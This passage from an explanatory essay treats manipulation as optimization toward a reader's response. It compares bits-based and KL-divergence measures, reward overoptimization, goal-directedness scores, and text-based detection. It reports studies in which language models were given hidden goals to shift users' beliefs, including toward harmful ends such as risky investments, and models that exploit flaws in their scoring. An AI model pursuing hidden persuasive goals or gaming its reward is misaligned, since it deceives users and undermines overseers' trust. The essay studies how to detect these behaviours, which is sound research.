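The older measure, which Flint contrasted with a broader definition of optimization, comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The auditor ranks the possible outcomes and calculates the probability p, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The optimization in bits is −log₂ p, so each extra bit halves the probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. The probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, which makes 2 bits.

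For the charity, the outcomes are all the letters it might have written, ranked by predicted donations, and the baseline is one draft picked at random. 100 random drafts, ranked the same way, divide the full range of possible letters into 101 parts, which are equally large on average. Only one part lies above the winning draft, so the expected share of possible letters that rank above it is 1/101, or about 6.7 bits. With 1,000 drafts, the share is 1/1,001, or about 10.0 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits instead of the shares, which gives a higher figure of 7.5 bits for 100 drafts because a few batches contain an exceptionally good letter.

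This measure scores the final draft regardless of how it was produced. A writer whose only draft happens to be that good also scores 6.7 bits. An ordinary unselected draft scores 1 bit, since on average half of all possible drafts are at least as good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power, which this measure describes, from effort or "pressure", which depends on how someone searched. Under the amount version of the optimization account, luck shouldn't make a letter manipulative, so the auditor needs a measure of how the charity produced the letter.

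### Distance from a baseline

KL divergence provides one. It compares the probability of each possible letter with selection, q, to its probability without selection, p:

KL = Σ q(letter) × log₂ [q(letter) / p(letter)]

The ratio is a letter's probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. The formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the letters the charity would send. If the charity picks a draft at random, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0.

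For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. We can derive this by giving every possible draft a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A draft at rank u wins if the other n − 1 drafts all rank lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n drafts could win, so selection multiplies the chance of sending a draft at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winning drafts, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For 100 drafts, the divergence is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits.

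| Drafts | Expected share at least as good | Yudkowsky's measure | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.6 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 12 | 1/13 | 3.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 100 | 1/101 | 6.7 bits | 5.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits |

The KL figures are lower because most winners are not the best possible letter. Selecting from 100 drafts makes the best possible letter 100 times likelier, but it makes a letter at the 99th percentile only 37 times likelier, and one at the 95th percentile less likely than without selection. KL divergence averages over all of these, while Yudkowsky's measure groups together everything at least as good as the winner. The difference approaches about 1.4 bits as the number of drafts grows.

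Both measures grow with the logarithm of the number of drafts, so every doubling adds about one bit. Multiplying the drafts by ten adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the charity goes from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million.

Several rounds of selection are much more powerful than one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, proves that choosing among N fixed candidates can convey at most log₂ N bits about whatever judges them. One round with 200 drafts can therefore put at most 7.6 bits of information about readers into the letter. Suppose the charity instead picks the best of 100 drafts, writes 100 variations on it, and picks the best of those. It has still written 200 drafts, but the limit is now 13.3 bits. If its writers study all the scores and then write something new, the limit doesn't apply.

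### When the formula is only a ceiling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which researchers often treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of 100 outputs is almost certainly the better one, so selection roughly doubles its probability, which is about 1 bit. The formula gives 5.2 bits and keeps growing with each extra output.

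The formula is exact if no two drafts ever get the same score. For real text, it is nearly exact when the same draft is unlikely to appear twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error for n drafts is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the baseline's most likely text. With 100 drafts, the error is below 0.01 nats if the baseline has no more than about a one in two million chance of producing any single text. A full-page letter should easily meet that condition, but a four-word slogan might not.

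For such cases they propose an estimate that uses the baseline's probability of producing the winning text. If the baseline writes the winning slogan one time in ten, picking the best of 100 counts as about 3.3 bits of optimization instead of 5.2. However, the correction only accounts for exact repeats, so it misses drafts that differ by a comma.

### The baseline may already contain advertising

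Both measures depend on what the auditor takes as the unoptimized case. Suppose letters with a made-up deadline always raise more than letters without one, and nothing else affects how much a letter raises. If the charity drafts its letters with a model trained on old fundraising appeals, half the drafts may have a deadline, and sending one counts as 1 bit of optimization. If a general-purpose model would include a deadline in only one of every 1,000 letters, the same letter counts as about 10 bits.

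Meta's ad-writing model shows how this could arise in practice. Jiang and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat, a general language model, trained it to imitate rewritten advertisements, and only then trained it on clicks. An auditor who measures from the imitation model leaves out what advertisers had already learned about readers and put into those advertisements. Measuring from Llama 2 Chat would include it, but would also include whatever the model learned about the ordinary form of an advertisement. Llama 2 Chat was presumably trained on plenty of advertising too, so even this measurement may leave out some of what advertisers had learned.

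People who responded to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether a measure like Yudkowsky's describes the world or only somebody's expectations. An auditor who fully understands the charity's procedure isn't surprised by the winning letter, so her knowledge might seem to make the letter less optimized. The reply was that she should work out how surprising the letter would be if nobody had optimized it, which she can do whatever she knows. This works well when the unoptimized case is clear. But one critic argued that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem, because that requires already knowing which results are hard to get. The critic seems to be right about text. The charity's random draft is a good baseline for its last choice, but there is no agreed baseline for everything that came before.

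### More bits without more donations

The charity ranks its draft letters by predicted donations, and a harder search also finds more letters whose predicted donations are too high. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with GPT-3 models that are now long out of date. They used a large scoring model in place of people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate its scores. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small scorer and checked them with the large one.

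The true score first rose with the small scorer's score, then fell. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

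Random forecasting errors explain part of this. If the charity's errors vary as much as the letters' true merits, and both follow bell curves, only half of the winner's predicted advantage is real. A letter predicted to raise $2,000 more than average will raise $1,000 more. But these errors only make the gains smaller, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must have made the true score fall.

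*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate scorer. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem.

The most recent successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), keeps KL divergence as the measure of "optimization pressure" and also accounts for the amount of data behind the scorer. In the paper's mathematical model, true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer can't gain more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence in nats. The gain also can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and p is the chance that a given text suits the task.

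Suppose the charity has compared 100 pairs of old letters, and 1 percent of all letters would suit the present appeal. The second limit is then about 1.5σ, however many drafts the charity writes. If it could predict donations perfectly, the best of 100 drafts would gain about 2.5σ. The model assumes that judging one letter teaches the charity nothing about any other, which is too pessimistic for real scorers. Still, when the researchers trained real scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score they could reach grew with the number of comparisons about as slowly as the theory predicts. An auditor therefore needs to know how many reactions the charity learned from, as well as how many drafts it wrote.

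These results also show why searches worth the same number of bits can have large or small effects on people. Picking the best of the charity's 100 drafts with perfect forecasts is worth 5.2 bits. It brings in about $2,500 more than a random draft if the drafts typically differ by $1,000 in what they raise, but only $25 more if they differ by $10. Likewise, picking the best of at least 12 replies increased the persuasiveness of political chatbots more with open models than with the leading commercial ones. Meta's training on clicks raised the share of views that led to a click from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. Meta considers that a substantial gain because small improvements are hard to get on a platform it has already optimized heavily.

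### Changes that have nothing to do with the reader

The best-of-n formula depends only on the number of drafts, so a charity that picks the most accurate of 100 letters gets the same 5.2 bits as one that picks the letter that makes readers feel guiltiest.

KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the score. If a baseline model uses British spelling in one letter out of 1,000, and the charity tells it to use British spelling every time, that adds 10 bits, though it may not increase donations. Gao and colleagues warn about this and about the opposite case, in which a very small but well-aimed change has a large effect. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. So an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a charity that selects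 from drafts optimizes harder than a company that trains a model.

Averaging over all users can hide a change aimed at a few of them. The model described earlier learned to give bad advice to the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded it. Suppose a baseline model would give such advice once in 1,000 conversations, and the trained model always gives it to those users and treats everyone else as before. The divergence is 10 bits for those users but only 0.2 bits averaged over all users, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two drafts. An auditor should therefore calculate the divergence separately for different kinds of readers, if she can guess which kinds matter.

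A proposal from an online discussion among alignment researchers would exclude the British spelling from the measurement. It counts only the smallest change to the baseline that would have raised the expected score as much as the actual process did. If the charity's scores follow a bell curve, the smallest change that gains as much as picking the best of 100 is 4.5 bits, compared with the 5.2 bits the charity used. (The original proposal takes the divergence in the opposite direction, but the idea is the same.) The proposal works for any score, however, so it still gives the accurate charity and the guilt-inducing one the same number.

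### Measuring optimization toward a chosen target

To isolate manipulation, a measure would have to count only the optimization aimed at a person's response. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, because it lets the auditor choose the target. In one of the paper's examples, someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction.

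In the first example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The measure compares two ways of predicting its moves, one that assumes it wants the cheese and another that guesses at random. The first method assumes whatever level of competence predicts the moves best. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the first method improves on random guessing by 1 bit. If it goes there 80 percent of the time, the improvement is 0.28 bits, and if it goes there half the time, there is none. When the auditor doesn't know the system's goal for the target, she tries every possible preference about the target and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behavior.

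For the charity, she could set the target as donations, guilt or understanding, and calculate a figure for each. But what she could learn is limited, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a target only through something else, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that other thing as toward the target. A letter raises money only by changing its readers' minds, so by this measure a charity that cares only about money is at least as goal-directed toward those minds as toward the money. This supports treating the charity as aiming at a response but, like the incentive test, doesn't distinguish explaining from pressuring.

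The auditor also can't calculate the measure just by watching the system. She has to try other ways of choosing letters and see how readers respond, which means experimenting on readers or simulating them. She can't avoid this by making the text itself the target, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input looks perfectly directed at producing that output. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff.

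None of these measures isolates the optimization aimed at a reader's response, at least for real messages. An auditor who has all 100 drafts can make a cruder check by applying Yudkowsky's measure twice to the same letter. Suppose the winning letter ranks first for predicted donations and 60th for how well it explains what a donation pays for. It then scores 6.6 bits for money and only 0.7 for clarity, so the charity evidently wasn't selecting for clarity. If it instead ranks second for clarity, it scores 5.6 bits there, and the auditor would have to look at the scoring rule to tell which ranking the charity used.

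### Records an auditor would need

The table lists the main records and what they would contain for Meta's ad-writing tool, going by the description that Jiang and colleagues give.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | Meta's ad-writing tool |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, with any penalties | Which response the process favored, if any | A prediction of which text gets more clicks, minus penalties for length and for moving away from a reference model |
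| The data behind the reward | Whose reactions shaped it, and how many | Past ads that differed only in their text |
| The starting model and its training data | How much earlier selection the baseline contains | A model that had learned to imitate rewritten ads |
| Training logs and saved versions of the model | How far training moved the model, and for which readers | A single round of training on past results |
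| Every variant tested, with its score, and the number of rounds | How selective the later choices were | The suggested texts, the versions the advertiser chose (up to five), and how each performed |

The reward is the most important of these, because without it an auditor can't tell whether the bits came from optimizing for the person's response or for accuracy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring, people repair the scoring, and further training adapts to the repair. An auditor who sees only the latest version of the reward could miss what earlier versions rewarded, though the model may still have habits it learned from them. If a company trains directly on comparisons, there is no separate scorer to inspect, so the auditor would need the comparisons and the instructions that raters followed.

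The stated reward may also differ from what the company wants. Meta used clicks because purchases, the real goal, are much rarer and give a noisier signal. An auditor judging manipulation should start with the clicks, since they are the response that shaped the text.

Measuring optimization requires a record of the rejected variants as well as the chosen one. If a charity keeps only the letter it mailed, nobody can tell afterward whether it wrote one draft or 1,000, a difference of 8.5 bits of optimization. Even a full log of Meta's suggestions and the advertisers' choices would miss any wordings that advertisers considered and rejected in their heads.

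## Detecting optimization from the text alone

Most people who receive a charity's letter can't see its drafts, scores or training logs. The same letter could be the first thing a writer typed or the best of a million drafts, so no test of the text alone can prove how the charity chose it.

A text can still be more likely under one process than another, but a single text provides only limited evidence. Picking the best of n drafts can't make any particular text more than n times as likely, because the text has only n chances to turn up among the drafts. If someone suspects that a charity picked the best of 100 drafts, one letter can therefore raise the odds that it did by a factor of at most 100. For the better of two drafts, the factor is at most 2. A letter reaches the limit only if it is about the best the charity could have written, and the examiner can't recognize that without knowing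 what donors respond to.

### One letter and 100 letters

The examiner can calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a writer who selects for donations would produce the text, divided by the probability that an ordinary writer would. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test detects more true cases than one based on this ratio at the same rate of false alarms. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) uses this kind of test to detect text written by AI, and limits false alarms because wrongly accusing a student of cheating does harm. Detecting AI authorship is different from detecting optimization, though, since people can optimize letters too, and an AI can write one without selecting for anything.

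Suppose 40 percent of ordinary charity letters open with a story about one child, and these letters always raise more money. A charity that picks the better of two drafts will send a letter with a story unless both drafts lack one, which means 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of its letters will have one. Such a charity is therefore 0.64/0.40 = 1.6 times as likely as an ordinary charity to send a letter with a story, and 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 times as likely to send one without. If the letters are independent, the examiner can multiply these ratios. The table assumes that one charity in 100 selects its letters this way.

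| Letters examined | Letters with a story | Likelihood ratio | Probability that this charity selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 25 | 16 | 19 | 16% |
| 100 | 64 | about 120,000 | 99.9% |

The examiner can learn almost nothing from one letter but can nearly settle the question with 100, even though the charity selects very lightly. The examiner could also test letters as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) applies this approach to streams of possibly machine-written text, ignoring small differences because human writers also differ from one another.

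Those differences are a serious problem because the calculation compares only two kinds of charity. If a director likes stories and puts them in 64 percent of letters, the charity will produce the same numbers even if nobody there thought about donations. Collecting more letters won't help. The examiner has to find out whether the charity's choices depend on how readers react.

### Changing the listener or the conclusion

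An experiment can test whether a charity's messages are optimized for donations by holding the facts fixed and changing the audience. If the new readers are accountants who give more when they see figures, a charity that selects messages for the donations they bring in will switch to figures, while a director who sends stories because he likes them will keep sending stories.

A good teacher adapts to her audience too, so the experimenter has to be careful about what to change.

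| What the experimenter changes | Effect on an honest explanation | Effect on a message selected to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener already knows | The message changes | The message changes |
| Which conclusion the speaker gains from | The message stays the same | The message changes |
| Whether the listener would agree once she understood | The message stays the same | The message changes |

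Giannouris and colleagues ran a test of the second kind when they had models summarize the same facts neutrally and then for an institution. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) studies persuasion with a game called the Stick Contest, which shows the logic in its simplest form. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter".

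If the sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, the contestant paid for "longer" does best to show the 9, and the one paid for "shorter" does best to show the 2. Both sticks are real, but the average is 6, so a judge who saw only the 2 would probably get it wrong. A speaker who only wanted the judge to answer correctly would also show the 9, so with these sticks nobody could tell that speaker from the contestant paid for "longer". If the experimenter then offered both a reward for "shorter", the contestant would switch to the 2 and the helpful speaker would still show the 9.

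Barnett and colleagues model a speaker's choice with two scores, one for how much a message helps the listener reach the truth and one for how much it moves her toward the speaker's preferred conclusion. A number β sets the weight of the second score and is zero for a purely informative speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that models of this family can also infer what someone probably wanted from what they said, provided that the true facts are known. An examiner therefore needs both the message and the facts behind it, which in Barnett and colleagues' task include the sticks that the speaker didn't show.

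Many listeners make this inference without mathematics. Of the 723 people who played the judge, two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When the first stick only weakly favored the contestant who showed it, such as a 6-inch stick for "longer", these people's judgments moved against that contestant, to about 35 on a 100-point scale where 50 is neutral. They apparently reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. The other participants stayed at 50. So people who know what a speaker wants can partly correct for selection, though the policy makers in the tobacco simulation did not.

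Language models write something different each time, so testing one takes many messages. Suppose a model mentions a charity's high overhead in 90 of 100 letters to readers described as certain to give, but in only 60 of 100 letters to readers described as wavering. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, but comparing just one letter of each kind would usually not reveal it.

Anyone can run this experiment on a public chatbot, but not on a letter whose author they can't question. The experiment can also miss optimization that happened during training, as with Meta's ad-writing model. To test for that, the examiner would need a copy of the model trained on different clicks, and only Meta could make one.

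### A score for following the listener

The examiner can score such an experiment with the measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues. The examiner assumes that a system with a goal U picks option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where β is the system's level of competence and is zero for random choices. The examiner then uses the value of β that best predicts the actual choices. The score is the improvement of this prediction on random guessing, measured as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two.

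Suppose half of a charity's readers give more in response to stories and half in response to figures. A director who always uses stories will suit half the readers and score zero. A charity that sends 80 percent of its readers the kind of letter that raises more money from them will score 0.28 bits per letter, the same as the mouse that went to the cheese 80 percent of the time. After 36 letters, that adds up to 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. But if every reader preferred stories, a director who used them only out of personal taste would get the maximum score, so the measure can distinguish a goal from a habit only if the situations vary.

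Detecting optimization from the text alone requires three inputs: the messages the system could have sent, the supposed target, and the effect each message would have on that target. All three are difficult to determine for text. Most random strings of words are gibberish, so if the options include every possible string, any fluent letter will look highly optimized. The examiner has to restrict the options to a narrower choice, such as which of six facts comes first, and then find out how readers would have reacted to letters they never received.

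A low score doesn't prove there is no goal. In one test, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent in a simulated grid had to reach. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because more ways of behaving would now succeed. Likewise, if a charity writes to people who would donate no matter what it said, its letters give little evidence of what it wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can be described in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same shots may fit both goals. A charity may similarly want donations, donations this month, or readers who feel guilty enough to donate. Their other main objection is that the measure assumes a single agent whose environment doesn't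 reason about it. When two agents each try to predict the other, the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

The second objection matters more for conversations than for letters, because in a conversation both sides can keep adjusting. A reader who suspects a letter's purpose may discount it, but she can't make the charity revise it while she reads. The objection about detail is less damaging if the examiner only compares two stated possibilities, such as selecting for donations and selecting for clarity, because she doesn't have to claim that she has found the charity's one true goal.

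### Counting manipulative tactics

Other researchers look for manipulative tactics in the text. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine experiments with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, and split each sample into three roughly equal groups. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues with one of these groups and not to deceive anyone in the other. The third group read cards instead.

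A second language model then checked the replies about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

| Group, public policy | Replies with at least one cue | People who switched sides, among those who began on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, told to use cues | 30.3% | 49% |
| Hidden goal, told not to deceive | 8.8% | 46% |
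| Cards | Not measured | 31% |

The instruction more than tripled the rate of cues, but the difference between 49 and 46 percent could easily be due to chance. People who received cues such as appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting.

Neither column measures optimization. The model had the same kind of target in both conversation groups, yet when it was told not to deceive, more than nine in ten of its replies contained no cues. The cards aren't an unoptimized baseline either, because the researchers chose their contents to favor one side. In the health experiments, the cards strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the model did when told not to deceive.

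The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants. When the model only had to help someone decide, 1.9 percent of its replies contained a cue, compared with 22.3 percent when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use cues. A reply from the model with the hidden goal was therefore about 12 times as likely to contain a cue and 0.8 times as likely to contain none. In this setting, finding a cue is fairly good evidence of a hidden goal, but finding none in a single reply means very little. Checking for these eight cues would also miss a model that had learned to persuade without them.

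The detector was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent on harder, borderline ones. Part of the difficulty is in the definitions. For example, an appeal to fear counts as a cue if it exaggerates a danger, and nobody can judge that from the wording without knowing how serious the danger is.

### Predicting how far people move

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether detectors of this kind can predict changes in belief. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Most participants got a version with a hidden goal that was either beneficial or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

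The researchers scored every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, detecting deception, or rating persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated reliably with how far beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. The other correlations were close to zero. This doesn't show that the detectors fail at their own task, because a detector can correctly identify the tactics in a conversation that changes nobody's mind.

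Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But even GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was off by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, because participants' beliefs moved that much on average in one direction or the other. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than this baseline, with an average error of 16.6 points. All four models are old, and newer ones may predict better.

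Even a perfect predictor of belief change would not detect manipulation, but it could supply the reader reactions that the goal-directedness measure needs.

A smaller but more encouraging result from the same study suggests that a hidden goal may be easier to recognize over a whole conversation than a tactic is in a single reply. Two people read 17 of the conversations and rated how strongly the assistant was pursuing a hidden goal. Their agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 when they labeled tactics in single replies. Their ratings of goal pursuit averaged 4.5 out of 5 for assistants with a hidden goal, harmful or beneficial, and 1.4 for those without. However, the sample was tiny, and the raters were checking for goals that the researchers had assigned, while an ordinary user wouldn't know what to look for.

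### Showing people the tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues built an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns the user that the assistant may be manipulative. From then on, the interface labels each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. The user can click to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it may serve.

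In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points toward that goal on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. People who saw the labels still challenged the assistant's claims roughly six times as often as its motives.

The labels came from the assistant's plans rather than the text of its replies. Before writing each reply, the assistant had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden goal, which the interface displayed. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label replies from the text alone, but they gave up on that approach. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a similar scale. A language model's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

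The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate information about an assistant's plan protects people, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can get that information from the text alone. It also included no honest assistant, so it can't show how often the interface would raise false alarms, or whether a general warning about any assistant would have made people almost as cautious.

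### Whether the rival accounts are easier to test

Some accounts of manipulation that focus on the listener have an advantage for a single message, because they can be applied without knowing the message's history. Researchers could apply Tarsney's standard, at some expense, even to a letter of unknown origin.

Other rival accounts are little easier to apply from the text alone. Noggle's 1996 account depends on how much guilt or fear the speaker thought the situation deserved, which may not be clear from the text. Klenk's account has the same difficulty as the optimization account, as the case of the trickster with rational voters showed.

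Two earlier examples show how the tests go wrong: the Monty Hall teacher with her 20 honest explanations, and the adviser on commission who showed the gambler only the blue arm's record.

| Test | The teacher's explanation | The adviser's record |
|---|---|---|
| Counting manipulative cues | Passes | Passes, wrongly |
| Measuring belief change | Flagged, wrongly | Flagged |
| Comparing with an ordinary writer | May be flagged | Probably passes, wrongly |
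| Changing which conclusion the speaker gains from | Passes | Flagged |
| Comparing with what people choose when fully informed | Passes | Flagged |

Comparing the teacher's message with ordinary writing may correctly show that she chose her words for their effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she manipulated her students. The comparison provides little evidence against the adviser because he had only four options. If an ordinary adviser would be equally likely to choose any of them, seeing the blue record alone raises the odds that he chose it for its effect on the gambler by a factor of 4 at most. We learn much more by changing his commission. If he earned it on the blue arm, which the gambler was already pulling, he would have shown her nothing.

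The last two tests can also fail. The full-information test flags the adviser who had no other record to show. Anna, who withheld facts from Bob in good faith, would pass a test that changed only which side paid her. To find out what she was holding back, the experimenter would have to change what she hears about Bob. If she mentioned those facts freely after hearing that they wouldn't sway him, it would be clear that she had left them out because of how she expected him to react.
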